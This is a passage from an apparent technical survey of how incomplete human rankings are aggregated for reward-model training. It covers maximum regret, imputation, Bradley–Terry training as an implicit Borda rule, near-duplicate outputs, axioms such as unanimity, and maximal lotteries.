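The output with the smallest maximum regret may be one that cannot win, like A in Bentert and Skowron's five-output example from the previous section. A can fall at most 2 points short of the winner, while each of the other four outputs could fall 3 points short.

Lu and Boutilier found the same thing under 2-approval and did not think it a problem. In a version of their example with 41 raters, ten have P and Q as their top two outputs, and ten have P and R. For the other 21, we know only that either Q or R comes first and that P is not in the top two. P has 20 points. It cannot win, because Q or R must get at least 11 of the 21 remaining first places and so reach at least 21 points. But a developer who picks Q may get an output with 10 points when R has 31, a shortfall of 21, while P can fall short by at most 11.

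This is a good defence if points measure how good an output is, because P is then the safe compromise. It is weaker if the developer has promised to follow a particular voting rule, since the rule would never return P once the rankings were complete.

### Steering the result by choosing the questions

A more serious objection is that whoever picks the questions can pick the winner, even if every rater answers truthfully. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) gives an example under plurality. Suppose 999 of 1,000 people like X best and one likes W best. The organiser asks each person only about W and the outputs they rank below it. The answers from W's one supporter show that it has at least one first place, so no rival can have more than 999, and W's maximum regret is 998. Every other output could have no first places while W has all 1,000, so their maximum regret is 1,000 and W wins by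 having the lowest.

Dey proves that, under all the common score-based rules, the organiser can make any output the sole winner this way, except one with the worst possible score in the full rankings. Under Borda, an output has that score only if everyone ranks it last.

To defend against manipulation, Dey suggests requiring a minimum number of raters to compare each pair. Deciding whether manipulation is still possible then becomes NP-complete, although, as with the earlier hardness results, some cases may still be easy. A simpler safeguard is to check the size of the regret, because a winner that could be 998 votes behind, out of 1,000, has won on almost no evidence.

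The same trick works on the other treatments. If raters answer only questions that W wins, W also ranks first when the developer averages over completions, and a model trained on those answers will learn that W is good.

### Averaging over completions

If all 64 completions are equally likely, A has a 70% chance of being the sole Borda winner. Such probabilities are hard to compute exactly when there are many outputs, but average Borda scores are easy. Suppose a rater has ranked t of the m outputs. Each unseen output is equally likely to belong in any of the t + 1 gaps around the ranked ones, so the output that the rater put in place k has an average place in the full ranking of

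$$k\,\frac{m+1}{t+1}$$

When a rater ranks three of four outputs, their average places over the possible positions of the fourth are 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75, which are worth 2.75, 1.5 and 0.25 points. The unseen output gets 1.5 points, the middle of the scale. The totals are 7 points for A, 5.75 for B, 3.25 for C and 2 for D.

The weak point is the assumption that all completions are equally likely. It gives A a 75% chance of ranking above B for rater 2, only because A came first among the three outputs that rater 2 saw. The two raters who compared A with B disagreed, and both put B in their top two. The calculation doesn't use that evidence about B to fill in rater 2's ranking.

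"Uniform" could also mean treating each missing comparison as a coin toss, instead of weighting completions equally. A would then have 6.5 points and B 5.5. But if a ranking has A above D, the tosses could contradict each other by putting B above A and D above B.

Assuming uniform completions does more harm as the number of raters grows. If 1,000 raters never saw B, its score will almost always be close to 1.5 points per rater, because the random places average out. The developer would seem to know B's popularity to within about a tenth of a point, even though no rater had judged it. The worst-case treatment allows any score from 0 to 3 points per rater. Lu and Boutilier cite research suggesting that real preferences are far from uniformly random, and their own procedure did well partly because preferences follow patterns.

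### Points for outputs a rater did not rank

Many systems score missing outputs by a fixed convention instead of considering the possible complete rankings. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) compare three such conventions for Borda elections with three candidates. When a voter lists only one candidate, the other two can each get 1 point, as if both were second, 0 points, as if both were last, or half a point, the average. All three conventions assume that the voter prefers the listed candidate to the others, which is unjustified when a rater never saw the missing output.

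The table applies three conventions to the running example, with the last row using the estimates from random subsets in the previous section.

| Treatment of an unseen output | A | B | C | D | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last place, with no points | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | The rater would have liked it least |
| Middle of the scale, with 1.5 points | 7 | 5.75 | 3.25 | 2 | It could belong anywhere in the ranking |
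| Ignored, with an average over the raters who saw it | 7.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 0 | Those raters are typical, and so were the rivals they saw |

A wins each time, but its lead over B shrinks from 3 points to 0.75. The choice matters more when some outputs appear much more often than others. Suppose 100 raters judge X and 60 prefer it to a random rival, while only 20 judge Y and 18 prefer it. X leads by 60 to 18 if missing judgements count as losses, and by 60 to 58 if each counts as half a win. If the developer ignores them, Y leads by 90% to 60%. Ignoring them is best if software assigned the raters at random, because even with 20 judgements, Y's true win rate is probably between 70% and 97%. With only two or three judgements, it is safer to pull Y's rate towards the middle.

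Filling an output's missing scores with its average score gives the same average as ignoring them. Polis, a website for public consultations, fills missing votes with the mean vote on each statement before it groups the participants. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) counts missing Polis votes as disapproval. This is a deliberate worst case for testing how well a selection of statements covers the voters, and would be a poor estimate of what people think.

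A language model asked to combine rankings can also apply a convention for unranked items without the developer noticing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given incomplete rankings sometimes added the unlisted items at the bottom in alphabetical order.

### Predicting answers from other raters

Statisticians call filling a gap with an informed guess *imputation*. The simplest way to impute in the example is to follow the majority of raters who compared each pair. This puts D last for rater 1 and C between A and D for rater 3. For rater 2, it puts B above C and D but doesn't settle the order of A and B, because the other two raters disagree. A beats B by 8 points to 7 if rater 2 prefers A, and loses by the same score if rater 2 prefers B. They average 7.5 points each, so A no longer has the lead it had under the uniform assumption.

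Copying the rater most similar to rater 2 would not break the tie, because raters 1 and 3 each agree with rater 2 on the only pair they both compared (A and C for rater 1, A and D for rater 3). Similarity is easier to judge in larger datasets. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) completes the shorter ballots in its collection of real elections by picking a random voter whose ranking began the same way and copying that voter's next choice. This assumes that people who agree on their top choices also agree further down.

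*Conventional Machine Learning for Social Choice* (Doucette, Larson and Cohen, 2015) uses trained classifiers to fill in incomplete rankings. One model learns to predict voters' second choices from their first, using the ballots that list both. It then fills in the missing second choices. Another model predicts third choices from the first two, and so on down the ballot. Any ordinary voting rule can then combine the completed rankings.

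The researchers tested this on 11 real elections, eight from the Debian software project and three from Ireland. They kept only complete ballots, then deleted the lower parts of some at the rates found in the original data, repeating the deletions 100 times per election. The deletions could change the Borda winner in six elections. The table shows how many places below the true winner each method's choice ranked on average.

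| Election | Imputation | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 2005 | 0 | 0 |
| Debian 2007 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Debian logo | 0 | 0 |
| Dublin North 2002 | 0 | 0 |
| Dublin West 2002 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Meath 2002 | 0 | 1.00 |

Maximum regret almost always chose the third-placed candidate in Dublin West and the runner-up in Meath. Imputation made mistakes only in Debian 2007, a very close election. Results were mixed for the order of all the candidates, which matters more for training a reward model. Maximum regret did clearly better in Dublin North and Meath, which had 12 and 14 candidates and few ballots to learn the lower places from.

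Later work also favours imputation. *A Restricted Markov Tree Model for Inference and Generation in Social Choice* (Doucette and Cohen) predicts each choice in a ranking from only the few just above it, which takes less data. *Social Choice for Partial Preferences Using Imputation* (Doucette) reports that imputation significantly outperformed its competitors on more than 50,000 decision problems built from real election data. However, a rater's unseen outputs are harder to place than the candidates missing from these ballots, because the ballots list people's top choices and the missing candidates belong at the bottom, while unseen outputs could go anywhere in the ranking.

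### Predicting answers with language models

Methods that use only rankings can't place an output that nobody has ranked, but a language model can use the output's text to place it. A reward model also uses the text, though it gives each output one score for all raters and does not fill in each rater's missing answers.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, made by 267 people during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. He fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and used them to predict the choices of the other half, giving the models each person's age, education, political views and other characteristics. The best model was right 77% of the time and several others about 70%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

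The predictions helped most when there was little data. The proposals' win rates calculated from the answers of 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining people raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

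All six models predicted liberals' opinions more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college graduates' opinions more accurately than those of other people. Some models' predictions also changed in more than 30% of cases when the two proposals swapped places. A developer who fills in missing comparisons this way may represent some groups' opinions less accurately than others'.

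Accuracy on individual answers is also a poor guide to whether the totals are right. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, compared prediction methods on 14 public consultations, including a language model on three of them. They measured accuracy on a randomly hidden 15% of the votes, and checked whether each statement's approval rate after filling the gaps stayed within the 95% confidence interval implied by the votes cast. Accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in how often the rates stayed within those intervals. No method kept more than 95% of the statements within their intervals in any consultation.

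One likely cause is that the methods had to fill every gap with a yes or no. If 80% of people approve of a statement and nothing else is known about them, the best guess for each person is approval. Those guesses are right 80% of the time, but they raise the estimated approval among these people from 80% to 100%. The developer can avoid this by counting each missing answer as 0.8 of an approval, or by filling it in at random with an 80% chance of approval. *Multiple imputation* repeats the random draws to make many completed datasets, and the variation between them shows how much the result depends on the guesses.

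The confidence intervals treat the people who voted on a statement as a random sample. If the voters were not a random sample, a method that correctly adjusted for this could fail the test.

### When the gaps are not random

Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the people or their opinions. They are *missing at random* if this holds among people with the same recorded characteristics, and *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing answers even among those people.

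Software that gives raters random outputs leaves random gaps. Polis doesn't, because it tends to show statements that are recent or divisive. Gaps also stop being random when raters can skip questions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 134 of 1,199 survey respondents left out at least one answer about the benefits or risks of AI. Those who did were more often older, female, less educated or less experienced with AI tools. To impute the missing answers, the researchers assumed that, within such groups, people who skipped a question thought much the same as people who answered it, which they couldn't confirm from the answers themselves.

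Suppose 100 raters are asked to compare a technical answer, A, with a simpler but less accurate one, B. Forty of them are familiar with the subject, and they all answer. Most of the other 60 skip the question.

| Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the subject | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar with it | 3 | 12 | 45 |
| Total | 39 | 16 | 45 |

A has 71% of the recorded votes, and filling in the missing votes at that rate leaves its share unchanged. But if the 45 raters who skipped the comparison would have answered like the other unfamiliar raters, 36 of them would prefer B, and B would win by 52 to 48. A developer could make this correction only with a record of each rater's familiarity, and would otherwise see a clear win for A.

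Whether to make the correction depends on what the comparison is for. If the developer wants to know which answer people like, the 45 who skipped count as much as anyone else. If the developer wants accuracy, guessing what uninformed people would have said makes the result worse, and their skipping probably helped.

Tests of imputation usually don't show how well the methods predict answers that people chose not to give. For example, Doucette and colleagues deleted choices from voters who had ranked every candidate, and assumed that the gaps did not depend on how voters ranked the candidates. Lequeu and colleagues also hid votes that people had cast.

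Some methods model why answers are missing as well as the answers themselves. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) did this for votes in the US Senate, where senators may be absent or choose not to vote, and reduced its measure of ranking error by 2% to 7% compared with the next best method. Such models still need assumptions about why people don't answer.

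A developer who can't defend any such assumption can calculate how lopsided the missing answers would have to be to change the result. The recorded votes favor A by 39 to 16, so B overtakes A only if at least 35 of the 45 raters who skipped (78%) prefer B. That share would be surprising if those who skipped resembled the raters as a whole, but 80% of the unfamiliar raters who did answer chose B.

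## Which voting rule does reward-model training amount to?

Developers who train reward models rarely choose any of these treatments deliberately. The fitted scores produce a collective ranking of all the outputs, including pairs that nobody compared, so training is in effect a voting rule. The rule depends on how freely the scores can vary between outputs, which pairs the raters saw, and how often they saw them.

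### When the best scores are infinite

In the simplest case, each output has its own score, with no connection to any other output's. Let w_xy be the number of times raters preferred output x to output y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best scores are the ones that make the recorded comparisons most probable, which means minimizing

$$L(r)=-\sum_{x,y} w_{xy}\,\log\sigma(r_x-r_y)$$

Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the outputs into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other.

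If one group never lost to the other, the developer can raise all its scores by the same amount. This doesn't affect the fit to comparisons within each group, and it improves the fit to comparisons between them, so the loss keeps falling however far the scores rise. This can't happen if, in every split, each group lost at least once to the other. Scores that move apart without limit create a growing gap between some higher-scoring group and some lower-scoring group. The lower group won at least one comparison against the higher group, and the loss on that comparison grows without limit as the gap widens.

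The running example fails the test because C and D never beat A or B. Any prompt ranked by a single rater also fails, because that rater's top output never lost. A typical InstructGPT prompt therefore has no finite best scores of its own. DPO has the same problem, since its loss has the same form and keeps falling as the rejected output's probability approaches zero.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which makes the best scores finite and unique. In the example, the penalty also puts A ahead of B, although each beat the other once. With λ = 0.1, the scores are about 1.61 for A, 1.53 for B, −0.80 for C and −2.34 for D. A leads because it beat C or D four times and B did so only twice, so more comparisons push A's score up against the penalty.

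This lead shrinks towards zero as the penalty weakens. If the developer first averages the comparisons for each pair so that every pair counts once, A and B tie exactly, whatever the penalty.

### What shared features add

Real reward models calculate scores instead of storing a separate one for each output. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model turns the prompt and output into a list of numbers, called features, and a small scoring function turns the features into a score.

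Shared features let the model predict preferences between outputs that nobody compared. If the scoring function is linear, the gap between two scores depends only on how the two outputs' features differ. Suppose the main difference between C and D is that C cites a source. Comparisons of cited and uncited answers to other prompts then determine most of the gap between C and D, even if no rater saw the two together. The prediction is good only if citing a source matters about as much for this prompt as it did for the others.

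The choice of features also limits which outputs the model can tell apart. Dong and colleagues give an example with three outputs whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each by two to one. A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third outputs the same score, although most raters prefer the third. A model that uses both features can separate them but still cannot fit this cycle of preferences, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero and fitting the cycle would require them to add up to 3 log 2.

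Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from distinctions the features miss and one from inconsistent preferences. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. In the example, the two effects cancel because both models fit best when they give all three outputs the same score. Richer features cannot worsen the best possible fit, since a model need not use the extra detail. In the researchers' experiments, loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, probably partly because of limited data or imperfect fitting.

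### Splitting rankings into pairs

Splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, treats the pairs as independent judgements and multiplies their probabilities. If three outputs A, B and C are equally good, each of the six possible rankings gets a probability of 1/8, for a total of 3/4. The remaining 1/4 goes to two cycles that no ranking can contain: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse.

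Splitting need not bias the scores. The Plackett–Luce model of rankings implies Bradley–Terry probabilities for each pair, so if that model is correct, fitting the pairs gives the right scores with enough data. The main cost is overconfidence. Suppose raters put K equally good outputs in random order. The number of outputs ranked below any given one has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. If the pairs were independent, the variance would be (K − 1)/4, which is smaller by a factor of

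$$\frac{K+1}{3}$$

For nine outputs the factor is 3.3. A developer who computed error bars from the 36 pairs would therefore count one ranking as more than three, and the error bars would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

Longer rankings also get more influence, because a ranking of nine outputs produces six times as many pairs as a ranking of four. Ouyang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs.

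### Why unrestricted training gives the Borda order

Now suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the pairs uniformly at random, and gives each output its own score. Let p_xy be the share of raters who prefer x to y, and set p_xx to ½. For one pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to r_x is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best scores, the derivatives for all of x's pairs and for the penalty must add up to zero, which gives

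$$\sum_y p_{xy}=\sum_y\sigma(r_x-r_y)+\lambda r_x$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty, up to a constant factor. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive this system of equations. The left side is x's Borda count per rater, plus a half. The right side is the count that the model predicts, plus a term for the penalty.

Once training has fixed the scores, the right side is the same function for every output, namely

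$$F(t)=\sum_y\sigma(t-r_y)+\lambda t$$

evaluated at t = r_x. This function always increases with t, so one output has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result, and in a simulation with outputs on a line, the scores they learned from comparisons followed the Borda count closely.

Because of this equivalence, reward-model training shares Borda's strengths and weaknesses. If every rater prefers x to y, then x has the higher Borda count and gets the higher score. But a majority's favourite can still lose. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) imagine five people ranking three colours. Two rank them red ≻ green ≻ blue and three rank them blue ≻ red ≻ green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red although most people like blue best. Without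 green, blue would win by three votes to two.

Borda also rewards strategic answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

### The order depends on which pairs raters see

Uniform pairs are a special case. Suppose the developer draws both outputs in each comparison independently from a distribution D, in which some outputs are more common than others. Without the penalty, the equation becomes

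$$\sum_y D(y)\,p_{xy}=\sum_y D(y)\,\sigma(r_x-r_y)$$

The right side is again the same increasing function for every output. Training therefore orders outputs by how often they beat a rival drawn from D, which is a Borda count that gives more weight to common rivals. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves the same for DPO, where the score reflects how much training has raised an output's probability.

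In the colour example, red scores higher than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the options people see, so the result can change even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

Shirali and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which two types of rater are equally common and each type follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own scores.

| Output | Score for the first type | Score for the second type |
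|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Over the whole population, output 2 beats output 1 in 50.2% of comparisons. Against output 3, output 1 wins 57.5% of the time and output 2 wins 52.0%. If output 3 makes up 2% of the outputs shown and the other two share the rest equally, the comparisons between outputs 1 and 2 matter most, and output 2 gets the higher reward-model score. If output 3's share rises to 4%, output 1 gets the higher reward-model score, even though output 2 has the higher average score across raters. The order changes at about 3.7%. These calculations are exact for the population, so collecting more data with the same shares would not change the order.

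The example depends on a near tie. The weighted win rates of outputs 1 and 2 differ by about a tenth of a percentage point when output 3's share is 2%, and by even less when it is 4%, so a real dataset would probably not show which is ahead. When all three outputs have equal shares, output 1 leads by 1.7 percentage points, but that lead depends on how noisy the raters are. If the score differences behind their choices were half as large, output 2 would lead.

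Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in survey data. They used answers from 5,101 people to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, and estimated scores for each of the four answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Moving a fifth of the weight in D from some answers to others changed which answer came first. The survey did not ask people to compare the answers, so the rankings came from a model of each group's preferences.

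In many datasets, the two outputs in a comparison come from different distributions. For example, a developer may compare a new model's outputs only with an old model's. Fitting then chooses scores so that each output's predicted number of wins, given the outputs it was compared with, matches its actual number. The resulting order need not be a Borda order of any kind. An output that wins 40% of its comparisons with strong outputs can score higher than one that wins 60% against weak ones. Adjusting for opponents' strength in this way is sensible if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but it can mislead if an output's chance of winning depends on more than the two outputs' scores.

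*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general description that covers all these cases. Training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the raters' true preference shares. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often raters compared each pair. If some Bradley–Terry model matches the preferences exactly, the weights do not affect what training recovers about the compared pairs. Otherwise, the model must get some pairs' shares wrong, and the weights influence which ones.

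Pukdee and colleagues also show how a developer can guarantee that a Bradley–Terry model fits: generate the preferred and rejected outputs independently, one from a "good" source and one from a "bad" source. The correct score is then

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and bad sources give to output y for prompt x. The fit is exact, but what the score measures is how strongly an output resembles the good source's work. That is useful only to the extent that people prefer the outputs typical of that source.

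How much data a developer needs depends on how far preferences are from 50–50 and how well the comparisons connect the outputs. If raters compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D, any estimate of the gap between A and D adds up three separate errors, so its variance is three times that of a direct comparison if all the comparisons are equally precise.

### Near-duplicate outputs

Language models often write several versions of nearly the same answer. With each extra version, other outputs are compared with that answer more often, even if the developer samples every output at the same rate.

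Suppose raters with the colour preferences above see three near-identical versions of red, three of blue and one of green. Green's share is one in seven, below the threshold of a fifth, so blue scores higher than red. If the developer adds a second version of green, its share rises to a quarter and red overtakes blue, even though green is nobody's favourite and the extra version provides no new information about what people like.

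Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training with a penalty is not robust to such near-copies, and illustrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who weighted food, art and romance differently. In the original data, descriptions about romance had the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest instead. The researchers acknowledge that one simulated prompt cannot show how often this happens in real datasets.

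One proposal is to weight each output by the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data. In one illustration, the space is a square with outputs at three corners, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output changes the balance between the three answers only slightly. The third output and its near-copy together get 0.42, while the first two outputs fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

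This method gives a weighted Borda order, but the weights no longer depend on how many copies the developer sampled. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to near-copies if every rater gives similar scores to outputs with similar features. In the Paris test, it kept the average scores roughly the same with and without the copies. The assumption about similar features is weakest for factual questions. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in a single digit and have almost the same features, even though only one is correct.

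### Unanimity can fail when scores share features

Borda never contradicts a unanimous preference, but a reward model whose scores share features can do so. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, in which an output's score is a weighted sum of its features. They assume that each rater's preferences also follow a linear formula and that the developer has everyone's complete rankings. For a broad class of loss functions that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, they prove that the fitted rewards can violate two requirements:

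- *Unanimity* (or Pareto optimality): if every rater prefers one output to another, it gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fitted scores follow that ranking.

The paper's counterexample has six outputs, made up of three originals and a near-copy of each. The table shows a version with four of them. In this version, two thirds of raters score each output by the sum of its two features, and the other third prefer outputs whose first feature is low.

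| Output | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | about 0.9 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | about 0.5 |
| S | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

Everyone prefers S′ to S, but the fitted reward ranks S above S′. The groups rank P, Q and S in opposite orders, and the best compromise spaces the three scores evenly. With these features, even spacing requires almost no weight on the second feature, which makes S′ attractive to the majority. Giving that feature enough weight to rank S′ above S would noticeably worsen the fit for the widely separated outputs and barely improve it for S and S′, because they are so close together. The fitted order also violates majority consistency, since it differs from the order two thirds of raters hold.

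Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* whether more flexible rewards prevent violations of unanimity. With three outputs that do not lie on a line, a linear reward in two features can produce any score differences, so the fitted scores respect unanimity. With more outputs, the fitted scores can violate it. Polynomials of any fixed degree can also fail with enough outputs, as can networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. However, more flexible rewards need more elaborate counterexamples. The counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 outputs, or 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten.

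The theorems assume fixed features, whereas developers usually train the features along with the scoring function. For any fixed set of distinguishable outputs, a sufficiently flexible model can also match the unrestricted scores, which respect unanimity. The results therefore do not show that large reward models often contradict unanimous preferences. A more practical lesson is that pairs with very different features can dominate the fit at the expense of pairs with similar ones.

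Changing the data can make linear rewards satisfy unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this, under some further assumptions, for data in which the differences between compared outputs point equally often in every direction and are all the same length, though majority consistency can still fail. They also suggest using written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, because a few principles agree on a pair far more often than a large group of raters does.

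Changing the rule can help too. Ge and colleagues show that training on the majority's choice for each pair makes linear rewards consistent with majorities, but that no linear rule that uses only majority choices can always respect unanimous preferences. They therefore propose a version of Copeland's rule that first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Then, for each place from first to last, it picks the output with the highest Copeland score among those a linear reward can put there. This rule satisfies both requirements, but the developer must know which output the majority prefers in every pair and whether that preference is unanimous.

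*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes unanimity and majority preferences as constraints in two linear programs. Every solution of either program satisfies the two requirements, but only the second program guarantees that a Condorcet winner is ranked first.

### One label per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about standard training. If each output has its own score and each pair gets a label from exactly one rater, training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first. This holds even if different raters label different pairs and the labels form cycles.

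The result follows from the Borda equivalence. With one label per pair, the share of raters who prefer x to y is either 0 or 1, so x's Borda count is the number of other outputs it beat, which is also its Copeland score. A Condorcet winner beat every other output, so it has the highest possible count. Because it never lost, its best-fitting score is infinite unless the developer adds a penalty.

The theorem is weak when each pair has only one label, because the "majority" is then a single person. When one rater ranks all the outputs for a prompt, as in InstructGPT, the theorem implies only that training reproduces that rater's ranking. When different raters label different pairs, the labels can easily miss the population's favourite. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to each of three other outputs, and a different random person labels each pair. A wins all its comparisons only 51% of the time,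 and only 17% of the time if there are eight other outputs.

Xiao and colleagues use the theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite the negative results. This seems too strong, partly because real reward models do not give each output an independent score. A network trained on thousands of prompts is fitted to many similar pairs, labelled by raters who disagree, and the fit averages over their answers. To the extent that this happens, the network behaves as if each pair had several labels, and the Borda result again describes it better than the theorem does.

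Even under the assumptions of Xiao and colleagues, training can violate unanimity. If the labels form a cycle, with output A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, all three get the same score, even though every recorded comparison of A and B favours A.

When a pair has several labels, the researchers suggest replacing them with a single majority label before training. The fitted order then follows Copeland's rule and, if every rater gives a complete ranking, satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. This is consistent with the finding of Ge and colleagues that linear rules based on majority choices can fail unanimity, because the scores here are unrestricted. In the example with colours, blue beats both rivals by three votes to two and now gets the highest score. However, a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous vote, so noise in close contests can change the order.

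The results differ mainly because of their assumptions:

| Analysis | Scores | Comparisons | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Separate for each output | Unlimited, with all pairs equally common | Borda |
| Shirali and colleagues | Separate for each output | Unlimited, with both outputs drawn from D | Borda, weighted by D |
| Ge and colleagues | Linear in fixed features | Complete rankings from every rater | Can contradict unanimous and majority preferences |
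| Xiao and colleagues | Separate for each output | Exactly one label for every pair | Copeland, based on the recorded labels |

The running example meets none of these conditions on the data. Some pairs have two labels and others have one, and no rater ranked all four outputs. When the conditions aren't met, a developer has to examine the fitted scores directly, as in the example, where the penalty put A ahead of B.

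### Maximal lotteries

A single score per output can't represent a majority cycle, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a *maximal lottery*. This is a set of probabilities for the outputs that no rival can beat on average. Let M_xy be x's margin over y, which is positive if most raters prefer x. The probabilities π form a maximal lottery if

$$\sum_x \pi_x M_{xy}\ge 0\quad\text{for every output } y$$

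Finding the lottery requires solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly for moderate numbers of outputs. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with probability one, so it always picks blue in the example with colours. Adding near-copies of an answer does not change the total probability that the answer and its copies receive.

The 23 voters in the first section's table have a majority cycle, in which X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three, and Z beats X by seven. The maximal lottery gives Y a probability of 7/11, X 3/11 and Z 1/11. Each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery's expected margin against each output is zero. Z is the Borda winner, so standard training with uniform pairs would give it the highest score, even though it has the lowest probability in the lottery.

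A developer can train a language model this way with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two outputs and predicts how often people would prefer the first. The language model then learns to write outputs that win as often as possible against those of a competing model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution approximates a maximal lottery, and in controlled experiments their method followed majority preferences where standard RLHF did not. As in standard RLHF, a penalty for moving away from the starting model shifts the output probabilities, in this case away from those of the maximal lottery.

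Like maximin, a maximal lottery depends on the margin for every pair, so it needs more data than Borda. For a pool of 50 outputs, it requires 1,225 margins, while Borda requires 50 average win rates. With only 1,000 comparisons of random pairs, the preference model has to predict most of those margins from shared features, so it can predict false cycles or miss real ones. In the running example, the recorded comparisons are enough to give C and D zero probability, but A and B are tied, so any split of the probability between them is a maximal lottery.

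## What is lost when each comparison comes from one anonymous rater?

The Borda count, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries depend only on the share of raters who prefer one output to the other in each pair. When every comparison comes from a different, anonymous rater, a developer can learn only these shares, however many comparisons there are, even though very different populations can produce the same shares.

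Suppose X wins 58.7% of its comparisons with Y. The table shows three populations that would produce this win rate. Each person's reward difference is their Bradley–Terry score for X minus their score for Y.

| Population | Share of comparisons X wins | Average reward difference | People who would give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds at +2, one third at −10 | 58.7% | −2 | 86% |
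| Everyone at +0.35 | 58.7% | +0.35 | 52% |
| 58.7% always choose X, 41.3% always choose Y | 58.7% | None, since the differences are infinite | 100% |

In the first population, members of the larger group choose X 88% of the time and members of the smaller group almost never do. The average reward favours Y in the first population and X in the second. The last column shows what a developer could learn by asking the same people again, if their second answers did not depend on their first. The disagreement is only noise in the second population but a stable division in the third.

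Anonymous comparisons also don't show whether the same people agree with each other from one prompt to the next. If raters split evenly between a cautious and a bold answer on every prompt, they may form two lasting groups, or the people on each side may change each time.

### Why the average reward is out of reach

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for a varied population should maximize the average reward. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores changes none of that person's choices, so they reason that the order of the outputs should not depend on these constants. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement, and equal weights are the natural choice. The requirement rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off group, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues propose in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), because the constants can determine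 which group is worst off.

But they also prove that no method can learn the order of outputs by average reward from anonymous comparisons. The theorem holds even with only two outputs and two types of rater, and it assumes only a continuous link between reward differences and choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for raters who never make mistakes, and Procaccia and colleagues had proved one for Bradley–Terry raters. More data would not help, because the two populations in the first two rows of the table produce the same comparisons, so any method that is right about one is wrong about the other.

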